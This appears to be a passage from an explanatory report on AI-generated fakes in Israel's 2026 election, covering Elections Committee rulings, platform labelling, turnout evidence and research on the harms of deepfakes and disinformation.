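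The labelling duty wouldn't have covered the ballot-slip, truck and Druze stories or the old photograph of Ahmad Tibi, because none of them is known to have involved an artificial picture. The anonymous Telegram channel behind the truck story could also avoid the ban on anonymous advertisements if it had no link to a party and nobody paid for the post.

### Was there time on election day?

The Joint List's accusation was in the news by about 4:45 p.m., when Middle East Monitor published its story, but an accusation in the press doesn't start the legal process. It is unclear whether the Joint List or anyone else filed a petition about the picture that day, or how long Sohlberg took to handle any other election-day petitions.

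A petitioner would have had just over five hours before the polls closed to write to Likud, wait for an answer, petition and get an order. Likud v Eisenkot took 16 days from petition to ruling, but in July the vote was three months away and the case raised a new legal question. On election day an interim order would have been the obvious tool. Sohlberg refused one in July mainly because the petitioner had delayed, and that reason wouldn't have applied.

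Proof would have been a bigger problem. The Committee is responsible for ballot slips, so it could ask its polling stations about damage and answer the Channel 14 report without waiting for a petition. To judge whether the Sakhnin picture was genuine, it would have needed someone to analyse the file or compare it with the city's polling stations. Even then, an order at 8 p.m. would have come too late for people who had seen the picture in the afternoon and already voted.

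### What did the platforms do?

The large platforms have their own rules on AI content. In 2024 Meta began adding an "AI info" label to realistic AI-generated pictures and videos if it detected a technical marker or the user disclosed using AI. TikTok has required users to label realistic AI content since 2023, and it doesn't accept political advertising. X has prohibited manipulated media that could deceive people and cause harm, but it relies heavily on Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. Telegram has intervened least of the four, concentrating on offences such as fraud and calls for violence.

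These systems are weakest against a picture like the one from Sakhnin. The technical marker may be missing, and someone who doesn't know a picture is fake won't disclose it. A Community Note appears only after enough users with different views have rated it helpful, which may take hours. In a country as divided as Israel, users may never agree on a note about the prime minister.

X did attach a note to one of Netanyahu's AI videos. The New Arab's *Israel PM Netanyahu posts AI video of political rivals transforming into Palestinians* (2026) describes the April video, in which Bennett and Lapid embrace and then peel off masks to reveal Palestinian members of the Knesset. The note drew accusations of racism, so letting users write corrections doesn't guarantee good ones. It is unclear whether X added a note or label to the Sakhnin picture before the polls closed.

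The platforms' record on fake accounts was also mixed. X removed the "Miriam Kozak" account, but Meta was slow to act on a fan group in Naama Lazimi's name, even though she was a member of parliament and had complained about it herself. An ordinary user would probably have had even less success.

### Should enforcement be faster and stricter?

The case for tougher enforcement is mostly about incentives. In an editorial published three months before the vote, The Jerusalem Post argued that campaigns may decide breaking the rules is worth it if the worst penalty is having to label a post or delete it after it has spread. It called for a fast and transparent complaints process, meaningful penalties, and holding parties responsible for coordinated material that supporters publish on their behalf. The Eisenkot ruling supports the point about penalties, since the party was able to use the video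 for almost four weeks at a cost of 5,000 shekels.

In response to the fake picture of Bennett and Lapid, the Israel Democracy Institute's *National Elections 2026* page went beyond labelling and called for "urgent steps" to prohibit such material against opponents. The institute's later opinion to the Knesset was milder and stressed that labelling neither bans AI nor limits the content of a political message. The institute acknowledged studies finding that labels don't necessarily make AI material less persuasive, but argued that voters are still entitled to know what they are looking at.

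A ban would be a greater threat to free speech. Even while ruling against Eisenkot, Sohlberg wrote that election law limits campaigning but that judges must take care not to limit the political argument itself. He reasoned that the Knesset had chosen to restrict the use of the army, and that Eisenkot could make the same points in other ways. He was firmer in the Bennett case, where he held that political speech doesn't include a "freedom to fabricate reality".

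Satire is easier to protect if the test is deception. The Jerusalem Post also suggested this distinction, separating an absurd caricature from a fabricated recording meant to convince voters. Likud's video of Eisenkot in a field of flowers would be legal under this test. The test is less helpful for Smotrich's video, which its makers could describe as a warning about the future. Sohlberg sensibly considered what viewers of that video were likely to believe instead of what the party said it meant.

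The Committee's capacity is a more practical limit. Sohlberg decided case 26 on 7 May, and Likud filed case 87 on 21 July. If the Committee numbers petitions in order, about 60 arrived in between, before the busiest part of the campaign. Politicians went on to publish roughly 7,500 posts that used AI by election day. If rivals had challenged one in 100, the chair would have had 75 more cases.

One judge can't examine each of those as closely as Sohlberg examined the Eisenkot video, which his eight-page decision describes almost shot by shot. For the last few days before a vote, the Committee could have a simpler procedure for realistic fakes only. Technical experts would be on call, the other side would have an hour to reply, and the Committee would order an interim label instead of a deletion. A real picture labelled by mistake would still be visible, so the label would do less damage than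 a wrongful removal, but a politician could still use it to dismiss genuine evidence.

Rules on AI could also be used for partisan ends. Katzman (2026), in *The link between Netanyahu family photos, AI and Israel's approaching election*, supported limits on AI during campaigns but warned against letting the government or any party decide what citizens may see. Parties already choose their petitions for political reasons. Eisenkot's side hinted at this when it questioned the timing of Likud's complaint and pointed to a picture of Netanyahu with soldiers on Likud's own Facebook page. Sohlberg replied that one side's possible breach doesn't excuse the other's, and that a separate petition about the picture was pending.

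His record gives little support to a charge of bias, since two of the three rulings went against parties in Netanyahu's bloc and one against its main challenger. But three cases are too few to prove much. The outgoing coalition usually has a majority on the full Committee, as the Israel Democracy Institute told the Knesset. Powers to act faster would therefore be much safer with the Committee's chair, who is a judge, than with its members.

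## Did the fakes change how people voted?

There is no good public evidence that the election-day fakes changed how anyone voted. They may have had some effect, but it was probably too small to see in the official results, which also reflect a war and months of campaigning. Netanyahu's bloc lost 11 seats, but it might have lost more without his posts.

### Four separate claims

Blizovsky proposes four levels for judging AI in elections, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. This helps to avoid the common mistake of treating a fake's existence as evidence that it worked.

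| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Election day in Israel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool can make convincing fakes | A demonstration | Not in doubt |
| Someone used it | Analysis of the file, or an admission | FakeReporter and the BBC found that Netanyahu shared fake pictures |
| People spread the fakes in a coordinated way | Linked accounts, matching posts, leaked instructions | Suspected for the network linked to Iran; the crowd picture spread openly |
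| The fakes changed behaviour | Experiments, repeated surveys of the same people, or turnout data that separate the fake from other causes | No known evidence |

Blizovsky notes that most published cases give no evidence about behaviour. Even proof that people believed a fake would not show that it changed their votes. Many commenters thought the deepfake of Ehud Yaari praising Netanyahu was real, but a Likud supporter who believed it would probably have voted Likud anyway.

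A fake can also change votes without any coordination, since a prime minister with a huge following can reach voters without a hidden network. Even a well-organised network may not reach anyone who is undecided. Kahan wrote that the false campaigns aimed to sway opinion, frighten voters and undermine trust in the results, but that isn't evidence that they succeeded.

### Fear, complacency or anger

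The picture of crowds at an Arab polling station could have affected turnout in at least three ways.

Netanyahu evidently hoped that his post, which he labelled an "emergency call", would bring out right-wing voters. In it, he told supporters to vote and to bring as many people as they could. His party had reason to think that such warnings worked. Plitnick (2015), in *Netanyahu's race-baiting was long-planned, not a 'lapse in judgement'*, relayed a Channel 2 report that the 2015 warning about Arab voters came out of months of Likud focus groups. Focus groups can show that a message frightens people, but not how many of them then vote.

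The Joint List argued the opposite, that some Arab voters would see the crowd and decide they weren't needed. This is possible, but experiments elsewhere suggest otherwise. Alan Gerber and Todd Rogers, two American political scientists, reported in 2009 that people told to expect high turnout were more likely to say they would vote than people told to expect low turnout. People seem to want to do what others are doing. Ahmad Tibi also told Arab voters that day that they were still behind, which would have reduced any complacency.

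Anger is the third possibility, and research on Arab citizens of Israel gives it some support. In January 2020 Donald Trump published a peace plan that threatened the citizenship of some Arabs in the Triangle, an area of central Israel. Weiss, Siegel and Romney (2022) found in *How Threats of Exclusion Mobilize Palestinian Political Participation* that the threat mobilised people. They compared the change in turnout in threatened places with the change elsewhere, which works only if turnout in both would otherwise have followed the same trend.

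Bochkareva, Silagadze and Stephan (2025) re-ran the analysis in *Replication of "How Threats of Exclusion Mobilize Palestinian Political Participation"*. They found no substantial errors but concluded that the assumption about trends did not clearly hold. Weiss, Siegel and Romney (2025) replied by restating their finding that turnout, political discussion on Facebook and registrations to a Jewish-Arab movement all rose.

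*Biased Policy and Political Behavior* (2016) describes a similar pattern. After the Israeli state replaced elected mayors with appointed committees, mostly in Arab towns, Arab voters in those towns became more likely to vote in national elections. But losing an elected mayor, or possibly losing one's citizenship, is much more serious than seeing an insulting picture on X.

### Why the turnout figures can't settle it

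Turnout rose among both Arab and Jewish voters, which fits all three predictions. If Arab turnout was 80%, it might have been 79% without the picture if anger added a point, or equally 81% if complacency took one away.

Arab citizens had many other reasons to vote, above all anger at the government. The Central Elections Committee had also disqualified Balad's leader, Sami Abu Shehadeh, from running, as Druckman (2026) reported in *Arab voter turnout surges as parties projected to nearly double their seats*.

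Druckman's figures for individual towns don't suggest a large local effect either. By 8 p.m. turnout in Sakhnin was 83.5%, about 15 points above its full-day figure in 2022. Turnout was up 19 points in Rahat, the other town named in reports about the fake, and 32 points in Umm al-Fahm, where the Joint List's leader lives. This comparison is a weak test, because Sakhnin started from a much higher level and people in every town could see the same post.

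A one-point effect would not show up in these figures, but it could still matter. One point of Arab turnout is about 12,500 people, and the Arab lists won the closest seat by about 7,700 votes. If 85% of the extra voters chose those lists, a 0.7-point rise in turnout from anger would have been enough to move that seat from Netanyahu's bloc to them.

An experiment on Facebook gives a rough idea of how much a single message can raise turnout. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues showed millions of users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already voted. According to public records, their turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher than that of users who saw no message. If Netanyahu's picture had worked as well on a million people who had yet to vote, it would have added about 3,900 votes, less than a tenth of a seat. A frightening picture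 from a prime minister may work better or worse than a friendly reminder, and some of the extra votes could have gone to his opponents.

The effect of the fake also depends on what it is compared with. If Netanyahu had posted a genuine photograph of a queue in Tayibe, his supporters might have reacted in the same way. The AI-generated picture would then have had almost no effect, even if the warning had a large one.

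### The warnings of 2015 and 2019

The best-known evidence that such warnings work comes from Mina Tzemach, an Israeli television pollster. The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu's 'Arab droves' warning may have been decisive in his victory* (2015) gives her figures for election day in 2015. At noon, her surveys had Likud three or four seats behind Isaac Herzog's centre-left alliance. Netanyahu posted his warning at 12:23 p.m. The two were level by 5 p.m., and by 8 p.m. Likud led 28 seats to 26.5, on its way to winning 30 to 24.

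If right-wing voters tend to vote later, Likud would have gained during the day even without a warning, so the timing only suggests that the warning had an effect. Ottomans and Zionists' *Lessons to Be Learned from Netanyahu's Victory* (2015), a blog post by someone who followed the turnout reports that day, puts the surge in turnout very late in the day. Tzemach's surveys had Likud level by 5 p.m., so a late surge can't explain all of its recovery.

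John McLaughlin, an American pollster who worked for Netanyahu's campaign, said Likud had recovered before election day. According to The Times of Israel, he said its last internal poll, two nights before the vote, put the party at 23%, the share it won. McLaughlin had an interest in crediting the campaign's earlier work, and Herzog, whose own polls had him five seats ahead at noon, had an interest in blaming the video.

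Likud's gains also didn't all come from new voters. The Conversation's *Netanyahu's givalt campaign brought him his dream government* estimates that Netanyahu took at least four seats from Jewish Home, a right-wing ally. ("Givalt" is a Yiddish cry of alarm.) Those voters would probably have turned out anyway, and their switch didn't enlarge the right-wing bloc. The article attributes the switch to Netanyahu's move to the right as well as his comments about Arabs, so it isn't clear that the video caused it.

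Arab voters' reactions in 2015 are even harder to measure. BuzzFeed News' *Netanyahu's Dire Warnings Of Arab Turnout Drive Rush To The Polls* describes Nour Aslan, a Palestinian citizen of Israel from Ramle who had never voted. An automated Likud text message warning that "the Arabs were coming" made her so angry that she voted and took her two daughters and her sister along.

In The Forward's *In Jaffa, Israeli Arabs Get Out the Vote*, an activist at the Joint List's base in Jaffa saw the opposite risk, blaming Netanyahu's talk of buses full of Arab voters for low Arab turnout. Two hours before the polls closed, turnout stood at 57%, ten points below one prediction. Rudnitzky's *Back to the Knesset?* puts the final figure at 63.5%, the highest since the early 2000s. The activist may still have been right, because turnout might have been higher without Netanyahu's warning. The main Arab parties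 were also running together for the first time, which gave people another reason to vote.

The September 2019 election has the same problem. Likud told a television channel that it had installed facial recognition cameras outside Arab polling stations. Analysts thought the claim was false and meant to intimidate. Euronews (2019) reported that the campaign seemed to have energised Arab voters and put off moderate right-wing ones. Arab turnout rose by about ten percentage points from April, but the Arab parties had reunited since then, which may also have raised turnout.

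There is no known study that separates the effect of the 2015 video from these other causes.

### How researchers could find out

Only voters who saw the picture before voting could have reacted to it at the polls, so researchers could start with the time it was posted. The Joint List's complaint was in the news by about 4:45 p.m., so at least one fake crowd picture was online before then. National turnout rose from 55.7% at 4 p.m. to a final 78%, meaning roughly 1.6 million people voted after 4 p.m.

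With hourly turnout for each polling station, researchers could compare the hours before and after the post with the same hours in 2022. A jump in turnout in right-wing areas would support the fear prediction. In Arab towns, a jump would support the anger prediction, and a slowdown would support the complacency prediction. But the post might not be the cause of any change, because Netanyahu posted several warnings, parties were phoning their supporters, and many people vote after work. The comparison would be more convincing if X released figures on how many users in each area saw the post, and when.

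A panel survey, which interviews the same people several times, could collect information that turnout data can't provide. Interviewers would ask people before election day whether they planned to vote, and afterwards whether they had voted, at what time, and what they had seen beforehand. People who planned to stay at home but then voted would be the most interesting group. Researchers would need to treat their answers with some caution, since people often say they voted when they didn't, and someone who read about the fake the next day may wrongly remember seeing it earlier.

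An experiment is the only one of these methods that could isolate the fake itself. Researchers could randomly show people one of four things:

- the AI-generated picture with Netanyahu's text
- a genuine photograph of a queue with the same text
- the text alone
- an unrelated post

They would then compare how determined each group was to vote, separately for Arab citizens and right-wing Jewish voters. Any difference between the group given the fabrication and the group given only the text would be the effect of the fabrication. Any difference between the text-only group and the group given the unrelated post would be the effect of the warning.

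Researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group of an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in turnout from about 80%, using the usual standard of statistical significance. With a typical poll of 1,000 Israelis, they could detect only a much larger effect. An experiment after the election could measure only what people intended to do, and showing people a fake on a real election day would be unethical.

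### What research on AI fakes has found

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster studied the harm AI fakes might do. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 items that Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. All were suspected of involving AI, but Full Fact was certain of it in only 33 cases.

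For each claim, the researchers asked in order whether it was false in a way that mattered, whether acting on it could do real harm, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people had the means and motivation to act. They judged that 46 items could have caused or contributed to specific harm, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so, for the reasons below.

| Reason for low potential | Items | Example |
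| --- | --- | --- |
| Only slightly inaccurate | 17 | AI picture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in American custody, when he really was in custody |
| Nothing important would follow | 19 | A sports car that supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, with 1.8 million views and mostly sceptical comments |
| Believers could not or would not act | 6 | A hurricane video that fooled mainly people outside the storm's path |

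Most items with at least a million views were among the 66, so the Sakhnin picture's 2 million views are weak evidence of its potential for harm. It might even belong with the picture of Maduro, because Arab turnout was high and a genuine photograph could have prompted the same reaction. By contrast, the story about the truck full of cash was false in a way that mattered, so its potential for harm would depend mainly on how many people believed it.

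The study has limits as evidence about elections. Its 112 items are not a random sample, because fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking, and "potential" is a judgement based on earlier research. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues write that they could not assess how far the political fakes affected attitudes or behaviour. Changing the outcome of a major election usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of votes, they note, but a single seat in Israel can depend on far fewer.

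Research on persuasion gives more reason to doubt that the fakes changed votes. The study cites Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's review of 49 field experiments in American elections, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Most voters have already chosen a side by then. Repetition over years may work better, and the study cites Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof's research on tabloid newspapers and Euroscepticism in England to support this.

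Conversations with AI can have larger effects. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues asked people to chat with a model that argued for one of the candidates. They reported in Nature in 2025 that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about ten points among opposing voters. But the participants had agreed to a conversation in which the model could answer their objections, whereas someone who scrolls past a picture of a queue sees one message, usually from a politician they already like or dislike.

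### Harm without changed votes

Fakes can do damage even if they don't change anyone's vote. According to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), a paper on how candidates use AI, earlier research shows that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about a particular candidate.

In Israel, it would be hard to separate such an effect from older distrust. In an Israel Democracy Institute survey before the vote, more than half of Israelis said they expected improper domestic influence. Pollsters would have to ask the same people the same question afterwards to measure a change. Even if they found one, Likud's accusation that Arab parties had stolen the election would be a more obvious cause than a false report about crumpled ballot slips, although the report may have made the accusation easier to believe.

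Warnings about disinformation can also reduce trust. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite US research by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, who found that alarmist talk about disinformation lowered people's satisfaction with democracy and raised support for restricting speech. A headline like the one on Kahan's story, about lies that conquered the internet, could have a similar effect. FakeReporter still has good reason to publish its findings, but exaggerating their scale can do harm.

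Hostility to Arab citizens is probably the more serious risk. But the surge in anti-Arab posts that FakeReporter counted after the election can't be attributed to the crowd picture, because Likud was alleging fraud by then, which could also have caused the surge.

The British study gives an idea of how such harm might build up. Eight of its items made false claims about Muslims or migrants, or about the authorities favouring them. The researchers thought these could worsen attitudes over time, and that two fakes, including one of masked men with axes at a Birmingham hospital, could help trigger or justify violence. They stressed that unrest usually has many causes.

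Dismissing real images as fake causes a different kind of harm. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend", because a dishonest politician benefits when the public knows that anything could be AI-generated. In September 2025, Trump said a video of items being thrown out of the White House was AI-generated after his team had indicated it was real, according to an Associated Press story cited in *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated political video.

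Politicians can gain support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation, at least when people have only read about it. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found this in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024. The tactic didn't work when people had watched a video of the scandal. The experiments took place before realistic AI video became common, so the tactic may work better against video now.

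In Israel, the fake queue could make it easier to dismiss real queues. People who claimed that Arab turnout was impossibly high had to explain away photographs and reporters' accounts of busy polling stations, and they could now point to one crowd that was fake.
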